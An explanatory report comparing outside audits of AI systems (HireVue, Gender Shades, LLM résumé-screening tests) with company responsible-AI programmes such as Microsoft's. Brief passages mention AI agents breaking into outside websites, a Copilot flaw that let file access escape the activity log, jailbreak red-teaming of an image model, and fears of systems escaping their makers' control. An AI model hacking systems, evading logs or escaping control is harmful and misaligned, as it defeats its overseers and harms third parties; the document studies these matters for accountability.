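# Independent audits of AI and data-driven systems compared with industry responsible-AI programmes

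## Audits, evaluations and responsible-AI programmes

A data-driven system is software whose outputs about people or content come from patterns in data. Such systems include the simple risk scores that some courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the large AI models behind chatbots. Developers build these systems and deployers use them on people. Both test them through responsible-AI programmes, which are the staff, policies, reviews, tests and documents a company uses to manage the harms of its own AI. Universities, newsrooms, campaign groups and specialist testing organisations also examine systems they did not build, sometimes with the developer's help but often without it.

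Findings by insiders and outsiders can be hard to compare, even for the same product, because the two may have asked different questions. This happened with a hiring tool from the American company HireVue.

### HireVue's video interviews

HireVue sells software that interviews job candidates. A candidate answers set questions in front of a webcam, an algorithm scores the recording, and the employer receives a ranking. HireVue told Fortune that about a fifth of its customers used the automated scores in early 2021 (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021); the rest had people watch the videos.

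HireVue's own staff checked whether its assessment scores would violate US employment law. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), a report by ORCAA, a consultancy that HireVue later hired, describes their method. For a category such as gender, the staff divided the pass rate of the lowest-scoring group by that of the highest-scoring group. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. US guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of discrimination. The staff accepted a ratio above 0.8 if the sample had at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall, and they also checked whether chance could explain the gap. HireVue would not release an assessment with a large and statistically significant gap. Where the evidence was partial, it advised employers not to reject anyone based on the score. In December 2020, the staff were still writing a journal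 paper about how they corrected such gaps.

In *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, an investigation for The Washington Post, Harwell (2019) examined the more basic question of whether anyone can judge a worker from a face and a voice. HireVue's chief psychologist told Harwell that facial movements could make up 29% of a score. The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose team had reviewed more than 1,000 papers on facial expression, answered that software can detect a scowl but is poor at working out what it means. Harwell also interviewed about a dozen candidates and printed the company's rebuttal, in which its technology chief called the critics uninformed and described the human recruiter as the "ultimate black box". HireVue declined to open the system to an independent audit, though it said it was exploring the idea.

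HireVue hired ORCAA the following spring. ORCAA asked stakeholders how the tool could fail and what that failure would mean for them. The stakeholders included HireVue's data scientists, psychologists and lawyers, a client, and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA then made a grid of stakeholders and concerns and identified the concerns that would be a dealbreaker for at least one stakeholder. The audit prompted an analysis that found one concrete problem. The software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they had too little content, and the rate differed by ethnicity because minority candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap.

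ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It acknowledged that it had examined only ready-made tests for early-career applicants and had relied on HireVue's assurance that the fixes were in place, and it warned that the case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* noted that the report contains no analysis of training data or code. HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion in a press release and called the audited case "representative". People had to accept a legal agreement to get the report. In The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021), Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI for bias, said that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". HireVue replied that the case overlapped substantially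 with the assessments most of its candidates take.

The audit does not answer the newspaper's report. ORCAA checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, which leaves open whether such scores predict good work. The audit also did not cover assessments of the kind Harwell described, which HireVue built from the records of an employer's existing staff, such as their sales figures.

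### What turns an evaluation into an audit

An evaluation is any systematic measurement of what a system does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for inspecting the companies that build the most capable models, uses the word similarly and distinguishes evaluation from verification, which is confirming that a specific claim is true.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts an evaluation as an audit only if it has an independent assessor, an identified target, stated expectations, and "the implicit or explicit objective of accountability". Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

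Independence here requires only that the assessor be "operationally distinct" from the team that engineered the system; the assessor may work for the same company. Many large firms organise risk control in "three lines of defence": the developers, then a risk or compliance team, then in-house auditors. In-house auditors can meet the condition, but engineers who test their own model do not. HireVue's pass-rate checks do not meet it if the people who built the models ran the checks during development.

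An audit has to target a particular system, preferably one in real use. This rules out studies in which researchers train their own prototype to illustrate a point. An audit can test a stand-in for the target, however. One audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source software it is built on.

Expectations can be as exact as the four-fifths rule or as loose as a company's published principles, and they may be moral as well as legal. A study that does not compare a system with any expectation describes the system but does not audit it. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) distinguish audits on the same basis from impact assessments, which are more open-ended inquiries into the effects of an organisation's use of a system.

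The requirement that an audit aim at accountability excludes the most research. Birhane and colleagues left out many academic papers that measure fairness or safety in the abstract, without connecting the results to a judgement about a specific product. The aim can be implicit, however, so an investigation may be an audit even if nobody called it one.

Some writers define audits more strictly. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires that the auditor have formal access to the system and reach an outcome such as pass or fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes deep access to non-public information in its definition. Ryan Carrier, who runs the audit-certification body ForHumanity, would go further, requiring independent standards, certified practitioners and no feedback loop to the company. He dismissed the reports on HireVue and its competitor pymetrics as "a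 consulting gig", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

There is a good case for defining an audit strictly, as an examination with access to a system's internals. People who rely on an audit want a verdict, and an examiner without that access can miss problems. But developers usually decide who gets access, so the strict definition would let them decide who counts as an auditor. It would also exclude the best-known work in the field, the newsroom ProPublica's analysis of a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. The analysis found that the score falsely marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The broader definition works better for comparing insiders with outsiders, and access can be treated as varying between audits.

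### The four stages of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide the work into four stages, though not every audit goes through all of them.

1. **Finding the harm.** The auditor settles which system to examine, who might suffer from it and in what way. Complaints from affected people are one source of leads.
2. **Choosing the standard.** The auditor states what an acceptable result would look like.
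3. **Measuring.** The auditor compares the system with that standard, by statistics, document review, interviews or other means.
4. **Communicating.** The auditor takes the results to someone who can act on them, such as the company's engineers, a regulator or the public.

Different parties can control different stages. In the HireVue audit, ORCAA led the search for harms and brought in people from outside the company. HireVue chose which product to examine, after ORCAA urged it to pick a challenging one, and set the terms on which others could read the report. The Washington Post controlled every stage of its own investigation but was weak at the third, because Harwell could not run the software and relied on published science and the company's own account.

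Academic auditors put most of their effort into measuring. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that few dealt with discovering harms or getting results to people who could use them.

### Why the labels confuse

The word "audit" came to this field from both social science and financial accounting, and an audit of a data-driven system may resemble the audits of either. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) connects the word with social science's audit studies, which for decades have used experiments to measure discrimination in housing and employment. In those studies, researchers who have not been hired by the landlords test whether they offer different terms to different groups. Most people, though, think first of the financial auditor, whom the company pays and allows to see its books.

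"Internal" and "external" are also used inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues classify any auditor with a contractual tie to the company as internal, including the "independent auditors" that large online platforms must engage under the European Union's Digital Services Act. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) use "internal" only for an organisation's own audit team and classify audit firms as external.

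The numbered labels have the same defect. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the profession, defines first-party auditors as employees, second-party auditors as contractors, and third-party auditors as those with no contract with the company. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) follows that usage. Raji and colleagues give an older convention, in which a second party is the other side of a contract, such as a government buyer checking what it has bought, and a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. Under that convention, work by journalists, academics and non-profits does not count as an audit.

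Different authors therefore classify ORCAA as internal, external, second-party or third-party. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist, co-wrote three of the works that disagree, so the confusion is not a dispute between rival groups of researchers. Raji and colleagues advise focusing on the actual institutional arrangements rather than the terms.

Companies can also benefit commercially from calling a study an audit. Pymetrics, which screens job candidates, paid university researchers to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, then advertised the result as a "third-party audit". Members of the research community objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Yet *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) notes that the university researchers published their contract and budget, received the money before delivering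 results, and kept the right to publish their findings. ORCAA's report on HireVue, also a commissioned audit, did not state what influence HireVue had over the wording. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the terms of the Pymetrics audit.

Four plainer terms follow from the tie between the examiner and the company.

| Arrangement | Who examines the system | Label in Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Label in Raji and colleagues |
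|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The company's own employees | First-party | First-party |
| Commissioned audit | An outside firm or researcher under contract to the company | Second-party | Usually third-party |
| Outside audit | People with no contract with the company | Third-party | Not conventionally an audit, unless a regulator does it |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside organisation admitted by agreement, with access close to that of staff | No exact match; second-party if the agreement is a contract | No exact match |

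The last arrangement is the newest and rarest. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of January 2026, even the most in-depth pilots at AI companies gave outsiders much less access than staff had.

### Who the outside evaluators are

Outsiders differ in what they want from an evaluation, and this shapes what they look for.

Academics mostly want publishable findings. Among the academic audits of products and models that Birhane and colleagues collected, 32.5% of abstracts mention some form of "bias" and 14% mention "accountability", and few papers demand a specific change. Many prominent papers have co-authors at large technology companies who are examining their employers' systems, so a paper with a university affiliation is not necessarily an outside audit.

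Journalists want to expose wrongdoing and often start from a reader's tip. The Markup and ProPublica combine ordinary reporting with statistics and build their own tools to collect data from platforms. Campaign groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union act for the people a system affects and want a policy changed or a technology withdrawn. They use the widest range of methods, including public-records requests, interviews with refugees and forensic examination of phones.

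Public-interest lawyers need evidence that will hold up in a legal challenge. Foxglove, a British non-profit, gathers testimony and documents for groups such as content moderators and gig workers. Commercial firms such as Luminos.Law use similar skills to help companies comply with the law. Luminos.Law markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential".

Specialist testers concentrate on general-purpose AI models and usually on particular dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Irregular evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. These organisations want to learn what a model can do before it causes harm, ideally before release, which requires the developer's cooperation. Bogen notes METR's own caution that its work with AI companies does not amount to meaningful oversight.

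Government bodies differ in their powers. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office checks compliance with data-protection law and can impose fines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology writes standards that it cannot enforce. Under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) test the companies' models for safety problems before release, while the developers can still fix them. Bogen rated the independence of the American arrangement only "moderate" because the parties had not disclosed its terms.

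## What responsible-AI programmes do inside companies

Microsoft sells AI models, platforms that customers use to build their own tools, and finished applications such as the Copilot assistant. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the third in a yearly series, follows several of these products from design to release. The company chose the examples and describes them favourably, but they are specific enough to show what its responsible-AI work involves.

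### An image generator goes through the programme

MAI-Image is a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft launched the first version in autumn 2025 and the second in spring 2026.

Microsoft's programme starts from six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Principles like inclusiveness are too general to test a model against, so the company turns them into an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. It wrote the first version in 2019, and more than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest version. Some rules cover every model, platform or application, while others cover particular situations, such as software agents that act on a user's behalf.

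The developers then work out what could go wrong. For MAI-Image, they identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. Fairness is not on that list, and Microsoft describes no test of whether, for example, the model draws only men when asked for a doctor. Yet fairness is one of the company's six principles, and it has added benchmarks for "fair representation of people" to its central testing platform.

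Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gives a further review to riskier products, which the company calls Sensitive Uses. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. One was Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's own records. The product team worried that people would leave out relevant facts. Someone with a sore calf, for example, may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. The designers therefore had the software ask follow-up questions.

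Work on MAI-Image's safety began with the training data, from which the team filtered violent images and child sexual abuse material. A model that has seen little of something is worse at drawing it. The team then tried to make the first version misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming:

1. The testers ran the model with no safety filters and gave it hostile prompts, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts worded to slip past a model's training. It produced some harmful pictures.
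2. They switched on filters that screen both the prompt and the finished picture.
3. They ran a set of in-house hostile prompts through the filtered system, looked at what still got through, and added more detectors.
4. They repeated the exercise on a public benchmark.
5. They looked at child safety separately and found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce children nobody had asked for. They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would now block some harmless pictures.

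For the second version, staff also checked more than 2,000 pictures by hand. They found what Microsoft calls "a very small number" of potentially harmful ones, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, and rated the risk as low. The company gives no failure rate for either version. A sample of 2,000 also can't rule out rare faults, because even if reviewers find nothing wrong in 2,000 randomly chosen pictures, the true rate could be as high as about one in 670 (at 95% confidence), and a popular image generator would produce 670 pictures quickly.

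Microsoft published a model card and a data summary for the first version. The model card describes what the model is for, how well it works and where it fails, and the data summary describes what went into its training. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for this information.

Assessment teams reviewed the test results and fixes at each release checkpoint. Across the company, Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day, and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. To handle the volume, it has employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then picks the rules that apply. Microsoft does not say alongside these totals how many products the reviewers stopped or sent back.

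After release, teams study the prompts and pictures that the filters flag and adjust the filters accordingly. Outsiders can also report faults. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and opened full AI safety or security cases on more than 600 of them.

### An internal audit in five stages

Most of these steps appear in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which sets out a procedure for companies that want to audit themselves. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The paper gives an unusually full description of what companies now do, but it is not the only source of those practices. It borrowed heavily from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and Microsoft already had its first Standard by then.

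"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" proposes an internal audit in which a dedicated team of employees examines a product before launch and can recommend abandoning it. The paper calls this work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". It illustrates the procedure with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients, one that wants software to screen reports of child abuse and another that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

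The auditors begin with *scoping*. They read the product team's plans, confirm which of the company's principles apply and look at similar systems elsewhere, but do little work on the system itself. They write an ethical review, consulting independent experts and people from marginalised groups, and a social impact assessment of how the system could change people's lives and how severe the harm could be. At this point only the photo booth looks harmless, because a mistake by the screening software could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

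During *mapping*, the auditors record who built each part of the system and interview those people, because decisions that seem sensible individually can cause problems in combination. They also start a "failure modes and effects analysis", a technique from safety engineering in which people list the foreseeable ways a system can fail and rank them for testing. For example, the photo booth may not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures where nobody smiles in a formal photograph.

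In *artifact collection*, the auditors gather paperwork, including a model card and a datasheet that records where the training data came from and how it was collected. If a document is missing, they can require the product team to write it. The paperwork for the smile detector shows that 77.8% of the people in its training photos were 45 or younger, which is a reason to check how the detector handles older faces.

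The auditors then test the system with inputs designed to trigger the failures at the top of their list. They rate each risk as high, medium or low according to how likely and severe it is.

In the last stage, *reflection*, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on fixes with the engineers. The consultancy could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and turn the automatic trigger off by default. It might cancel the child-abuse software. The auditors keep all the documents in one file so that others can later trace who decided what.

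Both clients in the paper are invented, so it explains how an audit could go but doesn't show that audits work. Raji and colleagues also leave the company with the hard decisions of which products to audit and how close a model's error rates for different groups must be for it to pass. The auditors judge the product by the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company and could end up managing its reputation, and they recommend internal audits as one check among several.

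Microsoft has a looser arrangement, in which product teams run the baseline tests on their own work and central teams join in for high-impact products. Only the reviews that involve central teams could count as audits.

### What staff say about the work

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who build or check AI in companies. Such studies can show what happens day to day before a launch, which written procedures do not. The researchers searched databases up to August 2025, followed citations until they found nothing new, and read every paper without help from generative AI. Two of them took structured notes, which the whole group then helped to sort into themes. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 studies, and the average interview study had 27 participants. Only two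 of the 161 studies ran a controlled experiment.

The studies describe progress. Up to about 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as part of their job. Those who tested for bias often did so because one employee cared, or because the company had just been publicly embarrassed. Some had orders to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for problems. Studies from 2023 onwards describe companies with established fairness tests and specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts. Some staff now have performance targets that include documentation.

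Most of this evidence comes from comparing early studies with later ones that questioned different people at different companies. The best single piece of evidence is a study in which the researcher Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

The obstacles have persisted. More than 120 of the papers found that even people assigned to this work lacked the training for it. Some ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to defend the model. Others tried to remove bias between men and women by deleting the column that recorded sex, which fails because other details, such as work history, can reveal a person's sex. Chatbots have made the work harder because it is difficult to define a fair answer when the system can write almost anything.

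A similar number of papers found that companies gave responsible-AI work too little support. Staff described understaffed teams working to deadlines and budgets that product teams had set. Managers pushed back when a check would cost money or delay a launch. These problems were worst at start-ups. Some staff burned out, and others chose projects with better resources.

Responsible-AI tools often do not fit the work they are meant to support, according to more than 100 papers. Company guidelines are too abstract for an engineer to act on. Fairness toolkits mostly check a finished model's outputs and offer little help with earlier choices, such as how workers label the training data. They also tend to be generic, although a hospital and a bank need to test for different things.

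Deng and colleagues collected practitioners' accounts of their work, which do not measure whether the products do less harm. The accounts also come from people whose priorities differ from the public's. Only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia. Most were about older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may differ.

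Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Any bias this caused would probably favour the industry, so their findings about obstacles are easier to trust than their findings about progress.

### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

Employees can change a system before anyone uses it. Raji and colleagues point out that outside audits usually come after launch, when the system may already have hurt people. An outsider could have discovered that MAI-Image adds children to trampoline scenes, but only after Microsoft released it, and could then only have asked the company to fix the problem.

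Employees can also see the training data, which companies often protect as a trade secret. If a model works poorly for older people, employees can use the datasheet to check whether the training photos included enough of them, while outsiders who notice the problem have to guess at its cause.

Insiders can also fix faults quietly, which is not always good. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without it showing in the activity log for Microsoft's office software. Microsoft repaired the log and searched more than 90 million entries in a separate internal record, finding no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. Only Microsoft could make that check, so customers have to take its word for the result.

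Fixing a fault before announcing it keeps attackers from learning about it. But if a company never announces the fault, people already harmed by it may not find out, and other developers may repeat the mistake. Deng and colleagues note that AI has no equivalent of the incident reviews that safety-critical industries use to learn from each other's failures.

### The ethics-washing argument

"Ethics washing" is the accusation that a company runs an ethics programme to improve its image without changing its products or behaviour. Critics argue that these programmes are cheap, that companies control them, and that companies use them to persuade lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners themselves worried that they were ticking boxes, or described fairness tests as a performance.

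The conclusion does not hold for every programme, since Microsoft's testers did change MAI-Image. But a company gives up little by making a filter stricter. The premises matter more in harder cases, where safety would require a company to give up a launch or a market, or to publish something embarrassing.

### Are the programmes cheap?

Complaints about staffing suggest that responsible-AI programmes are often under-resourced, at least compared with what companies spend on building AI. The best-known example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI that is smarter than people. OpenAI closed it in May 2024, when both its leaders left. News reports said that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher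 resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, publicly reaffirmed their commitment to safety and replied that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*).

Miles Brundage also left that October, as Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. He had led a team that advised on how OpenAI and society should prepare for very capable AI, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other departments. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the principles to products. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had been adding people to this work elsewhere.

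Closing a responsible-AI team does not always end its work. Deng and colleagues found that checks last longer when they are part of ordinary product development, so moving specialists into product teams can be an improvement. However, this does not justify the missing computing power.

Companies have also made some large commercial sacrifices. In September 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of a model over safety concerns. Delay is about the most commercially damaging thing a safety team can ask for when rivals are close behind, so the first premise does not hold everywhere. But both decisions came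 after AI agents from leading companies had broken into outside websites. A reaction to such public failures is weaker evidence than a delay over a fault that only the company's own staff knew about.

### Does the company control them?

Companies largely control their own responsible-AI programmes. They write the rules, choose the reviewers, and decide what to publish. Whether they use this control to suppress unwelcome findings is disputed.

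Critics cite Timnit Gebru's departure from Google more than any other case. Gebru led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and they had both helped write the 2020 audit procedure. Later that year Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which Google was developing. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. She says Google then fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google also says the paper ignored relevant research and fell below its standard for publication. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for the doubts the episode had raised. Two months later Google fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules.

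Former OpenAI staff have made similar complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of very capable AI, and said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Another researcher left, accusing the company of silencing research (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). Insiders said OpenAI had become wary of work on job losses and preferred to promote findings about the time its AI saves.

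Outsiders cannot tell from reports of safety staff being dismissed at OpenAI whether the company was punishing dissent or enforcing ordinary rules. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

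David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches over three and a half years before resigning in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

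Robinson objected mainly to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny, he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The objection also applies to Microsoft's programme, which relies on repairs after release too. That may be reasonable for an image generator, since one bad picture usually does limited damage, but it is much harder to defend for an agent that can break into another company's computers. Robinson wants AI companies to work to the standards of nuclear plants.

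Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, had resigned a month earlier and called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. Neither man's complaint amounts to an accusation of ethics washing. A programme can be sincere and still be too weak for the systems it covers, and a safety team inside one company cannot order a pause for the whole industry.

Companies give up some control. Microsoft, for example, has voluntarily agreed to let American and British government institutes test its models, and it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Employees' public resignations are a check that companies do not choose, but only people who can afford to leave can use it.

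### Do companies use them to forestall regulation?

This is the weakest premise, at least for the companies that now lead the field. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their most advanced models were dangerous, and that governments should regulate them and have independent testers examine them before release. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been asking for regulation for several years. eWeek reported that President Trump's adviser David Sacks has called the company's warnings a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit it.

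Critics answer that the companies want to write the rules. Experts and former government evaluators interviewed for a story carried by ABC News said Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be setting the terms of their own safety checks while preparing to go public. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms, such as the military use of AI. Companies also risk little by calling for regulation while the president opposes it.

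The evidence that regulation produces responsible-AI programmes is better than the evidence that these programmes prevent regulation. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff said the prospect of a law was one of their best arguments for more money and people. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws when it rewrote its Standard, and published summaries of its training data shortly before a Californian law began to require them. Microsoft also has a commercial reason for its programme, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes trustworthy AI as "good for business".

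There is a stronger case that responsible-AI programmes shape what counts as obeying a law than that they prevent laws from being passed. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman found that many American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws by setting up personnel offices and complaint procedures, which courts came to accept as evidence of good faith even where little had changed for workers. Ari Waldman later found the same pattern in privacy law. Deng and colleagues think this may already be happening with AI, and they want regulators to make companies show how they acted on the risks they found. Microsoft's account of MAI-Image shows this for one product, but its count of nearly 2,500 reviews does not show how the company acted on what those reviews found.

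## How outsiders test systems they do not control

Microsoft's testers could run MAI-Image with its filters off and trace a fault to the training data. Outsiders can seldom do either. They can send inputs to a product and record the outputs, ask its users for their records, request documents from public bodies that bought it, examine published training data, or talk to the people the product affects.

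### A purpose-built test set

In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Customers could not easily find out how well it worked on dark-skinned women, because the standard photo collections contained few of them. IJB-A, a US government collection, had about 22 dark-skinned women among its 500 people.

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Politicians are public figures, and governments post their photographs under permissive licences. The researchers chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because those parliaments had many women and because most people's skin is dark in the first three countries and light in the others.

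They then needed correct labels for every face. Three people, including both researchers, labelled each portrait as male or female based on names, titles and appearance. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using a six-point scale designed to judge skin-cancer risk. The researchers merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker" halves because people judging skin type from a photograph can easily be off by one step. In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Gebru had joined Microsoft Research by the time they published the results in 2018, so she was criticising her new employer's product.

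The products labelled between 88% and 94% of all the faces correctly. The errors fell mostly on one group:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately to check whether poor photography explained the difference in error rates, because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. South Africa's 437 portraits were sharp and consistent, and its parliament had both darker-skinned and lighter-skinned members. IBM's product still misclassified 33.1% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them could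 have been as high as 10%, but that is far below 33%.

The test does not show why the products made errors. None of the companies described its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest that the products had been trained on too few faces like the ones they got wrong. The cause might be face shapes or hairstyles that tend to go with darker skin and were rare in the training photos, rather than skin colour itself. The test also did not cover face recognition, which matches a face to a name and is what police forces use. The test used official portraits, which are easy to classify, so errors on ordinary snapshots were probably more common.

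These figures are out of date. A 2019 follow-up found much smaller gaps in all three products, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature.

### How many cases a test needs

A gap between two groups may be due to chance, and smaller gaps take more cases to distinguish from chance. Researchers usually choose a significance level and a power in advance. A significance level of 5% means the test will wrongly report a difference one time in twenty when the groups really have the same error rate. A power of 80% means the test will detect a difference of the expected size four times in five when one exists.

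With those settings, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance and power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the work.

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
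| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 0.3% and 34.7% (IBM's product in *Gender Shades*) | fewer than 20 |

Buolamwini and Gebru tested about 270 darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men, far more than they needed to detect the wide gap in error rates between the two groups. But an auditor with 200 cases per group would miss a real difference between error rates of 10% and 12% about nine times in ten. Over a million decisions about the group with the higher rate, that difference would mean 20,000 extra mistakes.

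Outsiders can often run only a few queries, because a product charges for each one, limits how many an account can send, or has to be tested by hand. They do best to look for large differences among a few groups, since testing more groups leaves fewer queries for each. An audit that finds no difference should also report the smallest difference it could have detected. Otherwise, a company can cite a weak test as evidence that its system treats the groups equally.

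Companies can also have too few cases. HireVue's staff accepted samples of 400 candidates with as few as 50 in one group. If 75% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group passed, a ratio exactly at the four-fifths threshold, a significance test on that sample would detect the gap only about half the time.

### Changing one detail at a time

Paired tests let auditors learn more from a few queries. The auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name, and any consistent difference in the results must come from that detail.

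Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models acting as recruiters. They gave the models résumés and job descriptions, changed the details that signalled a candidate's race and sex, and asked whether to offer an interview. With a plain prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated candidates of different races and sexes almost equally. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the best tenth of applicants. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

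A year earlier, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had found almost the reverse in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three models of a different type, which score how closely a résumé matches a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11.1%.

Both results may well be right. The studies used different models for different tasks, and Karvonen and Marks showed that a few sentences of context can create a gap where there was none. So neither study can show whether an employer's software discriminated against a rejected applicant, because the employer will have its own model and prompt. An auditor has to test the employer's software to find out.

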